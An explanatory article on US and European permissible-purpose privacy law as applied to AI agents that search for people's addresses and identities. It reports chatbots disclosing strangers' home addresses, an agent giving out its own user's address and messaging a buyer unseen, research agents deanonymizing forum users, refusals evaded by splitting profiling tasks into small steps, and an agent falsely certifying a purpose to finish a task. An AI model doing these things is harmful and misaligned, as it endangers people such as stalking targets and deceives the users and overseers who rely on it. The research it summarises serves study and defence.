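# Permissible-purpose rules for AI agents that retrieve personal information

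## What a permissible-purpose rule is

A permissible-purpose rule is a law that lets the holder of personal information release it only to an identified user whose reason for wanting it is on a list in the law. The United States has had such a rule since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act governs consumer reports, which contain information on a person's credit, character or way of living that businesses use to decide on credit, insurance, employment or similar matters. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows consumer reporting agencies, the businesses that regularly compile these reports, to supply them "under the following circumstances and no other". These include court orders, loan applications and insurance underwriting.

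The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 applies the same idea to the names, addresses and other personal details in state motor vehicle records. The 1989 killing of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer helped to prompt it. According to *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)*, a history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an obsessed fan hired a private investigator, who got her home address from her California motor vehicle record. The fan used the address to stalk and kill her. Senator Barbara Boxer, who sponsored a version of the bill, said that in 34 states anyone with a licence plate number and a few dollars could get a name and home address from a motor vehicle office.

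The requester can now be an AI agent, which is a program, usually driven by a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Some of these tools look people up.

### Three requests for one address

Suppose three AI agents ask a data service for the same woman's current address. One works for a landlord whose flat she has applied to rent. Another works for a licensed private investigator whom a law firm has hired to serve her with court papers. The third works for her former stalker, whom she moved to get away from.

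All three agents can send an identical request containing her name, the city she used to live in, and the field "current address". A filter that checks only the request has to allow all three or refuse all three. A permissible-purpose rule can distinguish between them because it requires facts that the request does not contain.

The Schaeffer case shows how easily the roles can be confused, since the stalker was the investigator's client. An investigator holds the same licence whether the client is a law firm or a stalker. Under the 1994 Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, a licensed investigator may use motor vehicle data only for a purpose the Act already permits, so the licence is not itself a permissible purpose. EPIC still finds it ironic that licensed investigators can get the data.

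### The four checks

A permissible-purpose rule can include checks on who is asking, for what purpose, how much data that purpose justifies, and what happens to the data afterwards. Different parties can carry out different checks.

The data seller is best placed to check identity, because it opens the customer's account and takes the payment. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives it that duty. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires a consumer reporting agency to have users identify themselves and to make a reasonable effort to verify each new user's identity. The industry calls this credentialing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, also advises tenant screening companies, in *When is a tenant background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?*, to verify that their clients are legitimate. A state licensing board can also confirm the investigator's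 licence, and the company that runs an agent usually knows which customer set it to work. But an identity check alone may well fail to stop a stalker, who can have a real name, a valid credit card and even a flat to let.

Purpose is harder to check because nobody can inspect an intention. The law relies instead on certification, the user's formal statement of why he wants the data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act accepts a "general or specific" certification, so a user may certify once for many reports. The statement has some force because a listed purpose often implies a fact that somebody can look up. For example, FTC guidance lets landlords get reports on people who apply to rent a home or renew a lease, and another FTC notice has landlords certify that they will use the reports only for housing. Somebody can check whether a woman has applied for a particular flat. A court can likewise confirm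 that there is a lawsuit in which someone has to serve her with papers.

The woman herself is best placed to answer the question, and both Acts allow release with her written permission. When a request fits none of the 1994 Act's permitted uses, a state motor vehicle department may mail her a copy of the request and withhold the data unless she waives her right to privacy. A stalker whose request went through that procedure would get nothing, and she would learn that someone was looking for her. If he lied to avoid the procedure, he would violate the Act's ban on false representation to obtain a motor vehicle record.

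Only the holder of the data can check how much is released, because only the holder assembles the answer. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026), a proposal for letting other people's agents query a person's digital identity, defines the task as releasing the smallest authorised portion of the data that answers the query, given the requester, relationship and purpose.

After releasing the information, the holder mostly cannot control how it is used. Users of consumer reports certify that they will use the information only for the stated purpose. Those who resell motor vehicle data may do so only for a permitted use, and must keep records for five years of who received it and why. In practice, recipients check themselves, and a regulator or court may review the records later. On request, a consumer reporting agency must also tell a person who obtained her report in the past year,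 or in the past two years for employment purposes. If she finds a landlord to whom she never applied, she has discovered a false certification, but for a woman with a stalker that may be months too late. Newer technical designs have the same gap. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a short-lived, purpose-like certificate for each request, but acknowledges that it does not prove that every later use of the data is proper.

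### Tiered access

A rule that checks the amount of data can allow access to part of a record. Under tiered access, the same search returns more or less data depending on the user's stated purpose.

The American statutes already sort personal information into simple tiers. A lender that wants to send people unsolicited offers of credit may receive names and addresses, but nothing that reveals a person's dealings with a particular creditor. A government agency may get a person's name, addresses and employers from a consumer reporting agency without one of the listed purposes, but needs one for the rest of the file. The 1994 Act sets apart "highly restricted" information, which Terms.Law's *Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* (2023) describes as photographs, Social Security numbers and medical or disability details. Without the person's consent, the Act allows disclosure of this information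 only for government functions, legal proceedings, insurance work and checks on commercial drivers.

One of the Act's permitted uses comes close to the landlord's case. A business may use motor vehicle data to verify information a person has given it. If that information is wrong, the business may obtain the correct information, but only to prevent fraud, pursue legal remedies or recover a debt. The woman has already written an address on her rental application, so the landlord only needs to know whether it is correct. A service built on this principle could handle the same search as follows.

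| Stated purpose | Evidence that could support it | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the address on a rental application | Her signed application | "Match" or "no match" |
| Serve court papers | The court's case number | Her current address |
| Get back in touch with an old friend | Her written consent | Nothing without that consent |

Computer scientists have long had similar designs. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) describes an online bookshop whose database attaches a purpose to every piece of customer data. The shipping program can read a customer's name and address but not the credit card number. The billing program can read the name and card number but not the address.

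*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents a finer version for AI agents that answer questions about data from watches and fitness trackers. The wearer grants an agent access for one of five purposes, such as scheduling or sleep coaching. Each purpose sets a ceiling on a scale of four levels of detail: a flag (did the person reach a threshold?), a bucket (above or below the person's usual range), actual values, and raw samples. For each question, ordinary program code outside the language model releases the least detailed level that answers it, up to the ceiling. A scheduling agent that asks about last night's sleep is told "below usual" but not the number of hours. The code gives a less detailed answer instead of refusing because a refusal would push agents to rephrase the question and try again. An agent also can't get more detail by claiming a different purpose,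 since the wearer fixes the purpose in advance and the code ignores any purpose stated in a request.

The three tested the design with nine models on invented people's data. Private figures leaked in 1 of 300 runs, compared with 55% of runs in which the model had the whole record. The low rate is less surprising than it looks, because the access rules in those tests withheld every figure that counted as a leak. The single leak was a number that the model had made up.

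The idea is harder to apply to people searches than to fitness data. The wearer of a watch decides what the scheduling agent is for, but the woman in the example has no say, because the asker names his own purpose. A stalker who passes for a process server gets her full address with or without tiers. Tiers do reduce how much honest users receive beyond their needs and how much a liar can get with the easier lies.

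### Purpose limitation in Europe

European data protection law also relies on purposes, but it applies the test to a different party. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) gives the example of a company that collects an address for billing and may not then use it to recommend products by location. The British version of the article, which Parliament amended in 2025, says explicitly that later use must be compatible with "the purposes for which the controller collected the data", the controller being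 the organisation that holds it.

A European shop that has the woman's address to deliver parcels must therefore ask whether handing it over is compatible with that purpose. It probably isn't for any of the three agents, unless a separate legal ground such as a court order applies. An American consumer reporting agency collects addresses to supply them to others, so the purpose of collection rules nobody out, and a permissible-purpose rule instead tests the person asking.

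The two systems also differ in who writes the purposes, since Congress wrote the American lists while each European organisation writes its own. Biega and Finck call writing them largely "an exercise in skilled legal drafting" and regard the ban on incompatible later use as a much stronger constraint. They also find virtually no way to check whether an organisation's stated purposes match what it does with the data. Any American rule that relies on the user's word has the same weakness.

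### When software does the asking

An AI agent acts by making tool calls. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) defines a tool call as naming a tool, such as one that runs a database query, and giving it arguments. For the woman in the example, the tool would be a people search and the arguments would be her name and former city. A separate service can examine each call before it runs and allow it, deny it, or ask a human to approve it. This check is a natural place to apply a permissible-purpose rule.

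Agents also raise a difficulty that a clerk at a counter never had. The user sets an agent's task but not its steps, as Berrick (2025) explains in *Minding Mindful Machines*. A landlord might type "check this applicant", and the agent might look up her address, then her relatives, then old lawsuits. The landlord had a purpose for the task, but nobody stated one for the search on her relatives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that under European law, too, it becomes hard to specify in advance what personal data an agent will process, or why. In *Tech futures*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns of organisations that set purposes too broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks, and of agents connected to databases their tasks do not require.

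Speed and volume also weaken the older checks. Boxer described a Californian who copied down the licence plates of five young women, got their addresses from the motor vehicle department and sent them threatening letters. Someone with an agent could run five thousand such searches with little more effort than five. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to verify new users, and one general certification can cover all of a user's later requests. An agency must still refuse a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the purpose is not a listed one, but a person or program has to notice those grounds among thousands of ordinary requests. Volume weakens tiers too. A stalker who can get only "match" or "no match" can have his agent submit every address in a town until one matches. *AskWearables* includes a daily limit on answers for a related reason, though Kodathala and colleagues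 did not test it.

Agents also lengthen the chain between the person who wants the data and the business that has it. The landlord may subscribe to a property management service, whose agent runs on another company's model and calls a tool from a reseller, which buys from a consumer reporting agency. Because the agency deals only with the reseller, the 1970 Act, as later amended, requires the reseller to tell the agency who the end user is and for which permissible purpose they want the report. With an agent in the chain, each company has to pass that information along intact, and the parties may not agree on who is responsible for it. The ICO lists unclear responsibility along the supply chain among the new risks of agents.

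Finally, there may be no person who reads each result. In the autumn of 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, and when the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!". Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* that Robb knew nothing about this. Meta told Robb that the disclosure resulted from permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. After he granted them, nobody checked who was asking for his data.

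Data can also move from one purpose to another within a single task. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tests a customer service agent for "purpose laundering", in which data that the agent fetched to help a customer goes on to analytics, a purpose its operator never declared. Having a human read the data doesn't guarantee against misuse either, since the investigator whom Schaeffer's killer hired passed the address on. But a court can question an investigator about what he knew, whereas with an agent it has only the records that somebody chose to keep. *AskWearables* writes a receipt for every release and refusal, recording the agent, the purpose, the level of detail and the reasons for the decision.

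## What AI agents can already find out about private people

Muse disclosed its own user's address, and other AI systems have disclosed strangers' addresses to people who did not have to explain why they wanted them.

In December 2025, Futurism journalists entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok immediately returned correct, current home addresses for ten of them. It also gave seven outdated home addresses and four accurate work addresses. In a dozen cases it supplied details about somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright only once. Many answers also included unrequested details, such as phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses.

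Grok retrieved these addresses from existing sources. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for EPIC, notes that Futurism's screenshots credited at least some of them to a data broker, a business that sells personal data on people with whom it has no direct relationship. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the disclosures as realised harm rather than potential risk. Thirty-three names are too few to give a reliable rate, but enough to show that such disclosures happen easily.

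ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similar requests from Futurism. In January 2026 Sherman asked those three and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four declined. His test was easier to pass than Futurism's because he named nobody. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Gemini listed four people-search sites by name, along with property tax records, voter rolls and court filings. ChatGPT described the same kinds of source without naming any sites, but named ten when Sherman asked for them. It also offered more help if he would roughly explain his purpose, though it had no way to check his answer.

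Sherman accepts that a search engine would find the same sites, and he mainly blames the brokers. His complaint about chatbots is that many people use them and their instructions are easy to follow.

AI agents sometimes suggest searches for personal information that the user hadn't thought of. Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that after Kalie Robins shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta AI began prompting her to look into information about her own family. A permissible-purpose rule assumes that somebody wanted the data before the search began, but in this case the AI proposed the search.

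### From anonymous posts to a name

The Grok test started from a name and looked for an address. Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can work out who wrote anonymous text.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, an early system in which four cooperating agents collect a person's posts, infer facts from them and reconcile contradictions. It inferred an average of 86 facts per person from the posts of pseudonymous users of the discussion site Reddit. On a separate set of Twitter accounts, a profile cost about $0.59 and took 30 seconds, against roughly an hour for a human. The researchers deliberately left out any automatic search for the person's identity, but they took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable and ran the inferred facts through LinkedIn's search filters by hand. This left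 fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the search to a single person. AutoProfiler can infer little about people who rarely post.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the rest. They needed targets whose identities they already knew, so they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web access a description of each person. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It was wrong about 25 and gave no answer for 86, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team warns that the sample makes the method look more effective than it is, since people who publish a link to their real identity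 have probably taken less care to hide it.

The researchers also searched as a stalker might, starting from a known person and looking for their pseudonymous account. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45% of the matching accounts. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Larger pools of candidates gave some protection. At 90% accuracy, the system found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, and the team roughly projects 45% among a million.

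Identification rates are lower for people who were actually anonymous. The AI company Anthropic has published 1,250 redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, and several groups have tried to identify the speakers. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that their agent had identified nine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate was probably higher among the scientists because published research leaves a public trail that most jobs do not. Both counts are uncertain because researchers match transcripts to profiles by hand and the participants never confirm the identification, a limitation that *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) acknowledges in its own results.

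To get firm answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups each named 47% to 48% of these people. The models' confidence ratings would be more useful to an attacker because they were often reliable. Identifications that the six strongest set-ups with web search marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time. But everyone in this sample had a public web page and had chosen to talk about themselves online, so they are poor stand-ins for someone in hiding.

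Agents can identify people from very little information. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent named the people behind ten of them. The agent also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations that came from at most twelve people. Ko and colleagues say that such cases show that identification happens but cannot show how often.

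Another of their experiments is more relevant to a purpose rule. They gave models pairs of small invented tables, one anonymous and one not, that had one person in common. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 nonetheless identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. An analyst could truthfully certify a proper purpose for that task and still receive an identification that nobody wanted.

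### From a name to a profile

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent research 30 consenting computer scientists, starting with a name as a people-search customer does. They gave the agent each person's full name and main employer or university, and it searched the web repeatedly, using each new fact to choose the next query. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human experts spent 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent found about 70 facts in only five minutes, with nearly the same accuracy as with Gemini.

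Academics are unusually easy to profile because universities and journals publish so much about them. The team therefore repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that had gone online without their consent. The combined sample was still small, at 60 people, and about half of them were academics. The accuracy figures also don't account for facts the agent missed.

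One volunteer's case resembles that of the woman whose address three agents tried to find. The agent followed a link from the volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. It used the times and places of café and restaurant posts to work out a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough income. No single page contained any of these facts, and the volunteer confirmed them all.

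### What developers refuse

Grok returned the addresses even though xAI's terms of service forbid using it for "violating a person's privacy". In the model card, which describes Grok's safeguards, xAI promises filters for harmful requests but does not list requests for personal information among them. Futurism also got Grok to describe, phase by phase, how a rejected former partner would probably stalk someone.

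The chatbots that refused Futurism and Sherman have safeguards that work against blunt requests. Chen and colleagues measured how refusals change when the request is less blunt. The table shows the share of their 30 academic targets for which two of the models refused to help.

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model without web access | 70% | 10% |
| Model with web search and extended reasoning | 0% | 0% |
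| Google's own "deep research" mode | 100% | – |
| The researchers' multi-step agent | 3% | 30% |

Google's research product refused every request, but its underlying model complied with nearly all of them once the researchers split the job into small steps. A step such as "pull the relevant facts out of this page" looks the same whether the page is about a stranger or a company. Chen and colleagues then instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, but at almost every step this made no difference.

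Other researchers got better results from similar instructions. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's success at finding a named target from 98% to 3%, but its score for completing the assigned task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5 became almost as safe and lost very little usefulness. Wen and Li report that a privacy instruction reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%. The results most likely differ because these two teams showed the model the whole task, so it could recognise the task's purpose, whereas Chen and colleagues showed it one fragment at a time.

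Even when the instruction worked, it mainly changed the answer. Among responses in Wen and Li's study that withheld the name, 37% came from runs in which the model had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. When the model has retrieved the name, the company running the agent would have that information in its logs even though the user never saw it. Checking the final answer can't prevent this, which is a reason to put the check at the search.

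Lermen and colleagues doubt that model providers can block this kind of use, because the attack consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which honest users also do. Providers also have no control over models whose weights anyone can download. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

A refusal is also a poor substitute for checking the requester's purpose, even when users can't get around it. The chatbots that refused to give Sherman an address would presumably refuse to give one to a process server with a court case number too.

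### Three routes to one address

An agent can look for the woman's new address in three ways. A licensed database sells to customers who have opened an account and stated a lawful purpose. A people-search page on the open web serves anyone, often for a few dollars or less, and its operator usually claims that the credit reporting law does not apply to it. If neither has the address, the agent can try to infer it from what she and others have posted, as it did with the volunteer who liked cafés.

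A permissible-purpose rule on licensed databases governs only those databases, so a stalker whom a data seller turns away can ask a chatbot instead. This would have worked on the first attempt for ten of Futurism's 33 people. Anyone who argues that the rule still achieves something has to show that the sources it doesn't cover are more expensive, less accurate or less complete than the databases.

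Cost is the weakest defence against being identified. Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change language models bring is a lower cost of identifying people, since they rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. Identifying someone used to take an expert hours and now costs a few dollars, which will not deter a stalker with one target. The cost matters more to someone with thousands of targets, since 5,000 identifications at $1 to $4 each would cost $5,000 to $20,000. But where a people-search site already lists the address, an agent has nothing to work out and the cost is close to zero.

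The inaccuracy of the open routes also supports the rule. Fewer than a third of Futurism's searches produced a current home address, and more than a third produced the wrong person. A process server or a lender cannot rely on such results, so businesses with a lawful reason have grounds to keep buying from a licensed seller and to accept its conditions. The errors protect the woman less than they seem to, because a stalker can try several addresses, and some of them will be strangers' homes. The errors are also not permanent. Grok's answers came from one product in one month, and the models in Wen and Li's tests could already sort most of their good answers from their bad ones.

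The best argument for a permissible-purpose rule is that licensed databases cover people who leave few traces online for an agent to draw inferences from. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match accounts by the films their owners discussed, they found 3% of people with one film in common between the two accounts and 48% of those with ten or more. A woman who has moved to escape someone can stop posting, use a new pseudonym and ask her friends not to tag her. But she can't so easily do without a bank account, a driving licence or a lease, and each of those puts her new address into records she doesn't control. A licensed database therefore adds most to what an agent could find elsewhere about the people who have tried hardest to disappear. The rule adds very little protection for somebody whose current address is already on a people-search site.

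The objection is strongest for people-search sites, but a wider rule could restrict what agents get from them. Chatbots can repeat a broker's page only while the broker publishes it. If the law required these sites to ask who wants an address and why, an agent without an acceptable answer would have to rely on inference, which is slower and fails more often for people who share little about themselves. Public records would remain open, but Sherman points out that getting them on paper meant knowing roughly where a person lived and going to a government office. A stalker whose target has moved usually doesn't know the new area.

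## The Fair Credit Reporting Act

In the late 1960s, a reporter for a major American television network invented a company, pretended it wanted to offer people credit, and asked 20 credit bureaus for 20 people's reports. The bureaus sent ten of them. The Senate cited the episode in 1969 as a reason for the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which became the Act's main interpreter in 2011, recounts the episode in its advisory opinion *Fair Credit Reporting; Permissible Purposes for Furnishing, Using, and Obtaining Consumer Reports* (2022).

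The Act counters that trick by imposing duties on the buyer of a report, the seller, and any business in between. In the earlier example, most of these duties apply when the landlord's agent requests a report on the woman who has applied for his flat. Lawyers cite the duties by the Act's own section numbers, which run from 601 to 629.

### Which files the Act covers

The landlord's request falls under the Act only if he is asking for a consumer report, which section 603 defines by its content, use, and source. The content can be almost anything personal, including a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information must be used, expected to be used, or collected at least partly to help decide whether the person qualifies for personal credit, insurance, a job, or something else on the list of permissible purposes, such as renting a home.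 It must also come from a consumer reporting agency, which is anyone who, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties.

The same eviction record can fall inside or outside the Act, depending on who supplies it and why. Smith and Bartholomew (2025), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update—2024*, cite Kidd v. Thomson Reuters (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that reports from the company's CLEAR lookup database were not consumer reports. The evidence showed that Thomson Reuters collected the information for government agencies investigating crime and fraud.

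Names and addresses also generally don't count as consumer report information unless somebody uses them to decide eligibility, according to the FTC staff report *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011). The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a separate financial privacy law, restricts what an agency may do with identifying details it got from a bank. But an agency that holds the woman's credit history and new address in one file needs a permissible purpose to sell the history and generally doesn't need one to sell the address by itself. The CFPB proposed closing this gap in 2024 but later dropped the plan.

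The Act treats the landlord's agent most strictly because the landlord wants to judge whether the woman qualifies to rent, while the investigator and the stalker only want to know where she lives.

### From application to notice

A landlord's permissible purpose comes from a general clause in section 604, which covers a "legitimate business need" in connection with a transaction that the consumer initiated. The woman initiated one when she applied for the flat. Until then, the landlord had no permissible purpose for looking her up, even if he had heard that she was moving to town and might be interested in the flat.

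The other purposes on the list include credit, employment, insurance, some government licences and benefits, and child support. Smith and Bartholomew point out that the list omits law enforcement, theft prevention and research. It also omits serving court papers. To get the woman's full report, the investigator would need a court order, her written instructions, or a client with a listed purpose, such as a creditor collecting a debt from her.

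The landlord then identifies himself and certifies his purpose, as section 607(a) requires. Before giving him a first report, the agency must make a reasonable effort to verify both his identity and his certified uses. The television reporter's company should have failed this check. An agency could ask for proof that the company existed, lent money, and had premises. From a landlord, it might ask for a property record showing that he owns a flat.

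Many landlords buy reports through a reseller. Section 607(e) requires the reseller to tell the original agency who the end user is and what the report is for, and to have procedures to ensure that it resells only for permissible purposes. If its customer might pass the report on, the reseller must have that customer identify each end user, certify each purpose, and certify that the report will not be used for anything else. The reseller must make reasonable efforts to verify this information before the sale. The FTC's staff report lists four cases against resellers from 1993 and 1994 alone, so resellers were a known weak point long before software agents were involved.

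If the landlord turns the woman down even partly because of something in the report, section 615 requires him to tell her. The notice must include the agency's contact details and state that the agency did not make the decision. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report and that she can dispute errors in it. If he relied on a score, he must tell her what it was. He may also have to give her the notice if he asks for a larger deposit than other tenants pay.

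Employers must do more than landlords, and do it earlier. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* that employers must tell an applicant about the report in a document that contains nothing else and get written authorisation. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, they must send that person a copy and a summary of their rights. A job applicant can therefore correct a mistake before being rejected, whereas a prospective tenant may learn of one only after losing the flat.

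Such mistakes are common enough that regulators have acted on them. In 2023 the FTC and the CFPB sued TransUnion's tenant screening subsidiary, which settled (Smith and Bartholomew). The agencies alleged that it had listed several events from one eviction case as if they were separate, reported out-of-date outcomes, and labelled disputed sums as judgments. They also alleged that it had failed to tell people which outside companies supplied the records.

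The notice also helps enforce the permissible-purpose rule, because the woman learns from it that somebody has read her file and why. But she receives it only after a decision against her. Someone who obtains her report out of curiosity makes no such decision and sends no notice, so she would have to ask the agency who had obtained it.

### What "reason to believe" requires

For the landlord's purpose, and for credit, jobs and insurance, section 604 lets an agency release a report only to a person it "has reason to believe" has that purpose. The agency doesn't have to know that the purpose is real, so one that takes reasonable care and is still fooled by a good forgery may not have violated the Act. But it must have some grounds for its belief about the particular user and the particular person the report describes.

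In its 2022 advisory opinion, the CFPB concentrates on the second half of that condition. It says that the purposes in this part of the Act are "consumer specific", so a purpose for one person's report gives no right to anybody else's. The main target was name-only matching, in which some agencies searched public records for a person's name alone and returned a list of possible matches. If the landlord's applicant has a common name, such a list might include the criminal records of several strangers who never applied for his flat. According to the opinion, the agency has then supplied consumer reports on the strangers without a permissible purpose. It can violate the Act even if the list leaves out their names, provided that other details identify them.

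The opinion adds that disclaimers do not solve this problem. An agency can't release the list with a warning that some records may belong to other people, because the warning gives it no reason to believe that the landlord has a permissible purpose for seeing those records. Grok's answers to Futurism, which often listed people with similar names, would easily fail this test if the Act applied to Grok.

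The consumer-specific reading would also limit whom an agent can look up. The landlord whose agent also looked up the applicant's relatives had no permissible purpose for those searches, because the relatives had not applied for anything. A reseller could enforce the rule with simple code that refuses any report unless the name, birth date and former address match an application on file.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It was one of 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day. The CFPB did not want the documents enforced while it reviewed them, and said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), a non-profit that supports consumers'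 lawyers, explains how those lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

The withdrawal probably weakens the Act's deterrent effect more than it changes the Act's meaning. The opinion based its reading on the statute's text, which is still law. For example, section 604 ties a lender's request to a loan or account of the person the report describes, and the landlord's clause refers to a transaction that "the consumer" initiated. But in Safeco v. Burr, in 2007, the Supreme Court held that a company does not wilfully violate the Act if its reading was mistaken but reasonable, and it considered the fact that neither the FTC nor the appeals courts had warned the company otherwise. An agency that goes back to name-only matching therefore now has a somewhat better defence against a claim of wilful violation.

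The opinion also describes cases in which real businesses had an improper purpose. According to a 2021 complaint, Vivint Smart Home obtained reports on people who had not applied for credit, in order to help other customers qualify. Clarity Services allegedly obtained reports to build sales presentations for lenders. Mortgage Solutions, a mortgage broker, allegedly answered bad online reviews by posting details from the reviewers' consumer reports. Credentialing would not have flagged any of the three, since each was the business it claimed to be. A check on each request might have caught Vivint and Clarity, because the people concerned had no application on file. No check at the point of release could have stopped the mortgage broker, which allegedly misused the information after getting it.

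### What a false purpose costs

The person whose report somebody wrongly obtained can sue, and so can regulators. Prosecutors can also bring charges in the worst cases.

| Violation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An agency or user is careless | The person's actual losses, plus legal costs |
| An agency or user violates the Act wilfully, which includes recklessly | Actual losses or $100 to $1,000, plus legal costs and possibly punitive damages |
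| An individual gets a report under false pretences, or knowing that no permissible purpose applies | Actual losses or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs and possibly punitive damages |
| A company knowingly violates the Act as a pattern or practice, and the FTC sues | A civil penalty for each violation: $2,500 in 1996, $3,500 by 2009, and more since |
| Anyone knowingly and wilfully gets information from an agency under false pretences (section 619) | A fine, up to two years in prison, or both |
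| An agency's officer or employee knowingly and wilfully gives file information to an unauthorised person (section 620) | A fine, up to two years in prison, or both |

The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes that the $100 to $1,000 range applies to each wilful violation. People whose privacy was invaded can recover this amount without proving financial loss, which may be difficult. If a company's agent wilfully pulled 5,000 reports without a permissible purpose, a class action could cost the company between $500,000 and $5 million before any punitive damages. The Act copes well with automation in this respect, because the speed that makes agents attractive also increases the company's liability.

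Public enforcement has been lighter. The FTC brought 87 cases under the Act in its first 40 years and could not seek civil penalties until 1996. A court setting a penalty must consider the violator's ability to pay, among other things. Some penalties go mostly unpaid. The order in a 2009 settlement with Rental Research Services, for example, suspended the company's $500,000 penalty. The largest penalty by 2011 was $10 million, against the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold reports to identity thieves posing as customers.

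The Act's criminal provisions matter most in the stalker's case. Section 619 refers to "information on a consumer" rather than to a consumer report, and section 620 covers information from an agency's files. On their face, both are broad enough to include an address the agency could lawfully have sold to someone else. A stalker who poses as a landlord to a credit bureau risks prison even if he asks only for the address. If he buys the address from a company that isn't a consumer reporting agency, neither section applies to him.

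Both crimes depend on what a human knew. When a form asks for a purpose, the landlord's agent might select "tenant screening" for someone who never applied, because that option lets it finish the task. If the landlord did not know this, he hardly obtained the report "knowingly and willfully" under false pretences, and the agent cannot be imprisoned. Section 604(f) still forbids him to obtain the report, with no exception for honest mistakes. But to win damages, the subject of the report would have to show that the landlord was careless or reckless in how he let the agent fill in forms. A court could well find that he was, at least if he had already seen the agent do this.

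### The landlord's agent

The Act puts its duties on a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company, a government body or another entity. A court is unlikely to treat a computer program as a person. The landlord therefore remains the user when his AI agent requests the report, and the legally relevant certification is the landlord's.

The landlord will normally have signed the certification when he opened his account, perhaps months before he installed the agent. The Act doesn't require him to certify again, but an agency may require a specific certification for each request. Under the current Act, an agency could require every automated request to include an application number or a copy of the applicant's signed consent. The agency could then check the landlord's claim about that applicant instead of relying on his earlier promise about all future requests.

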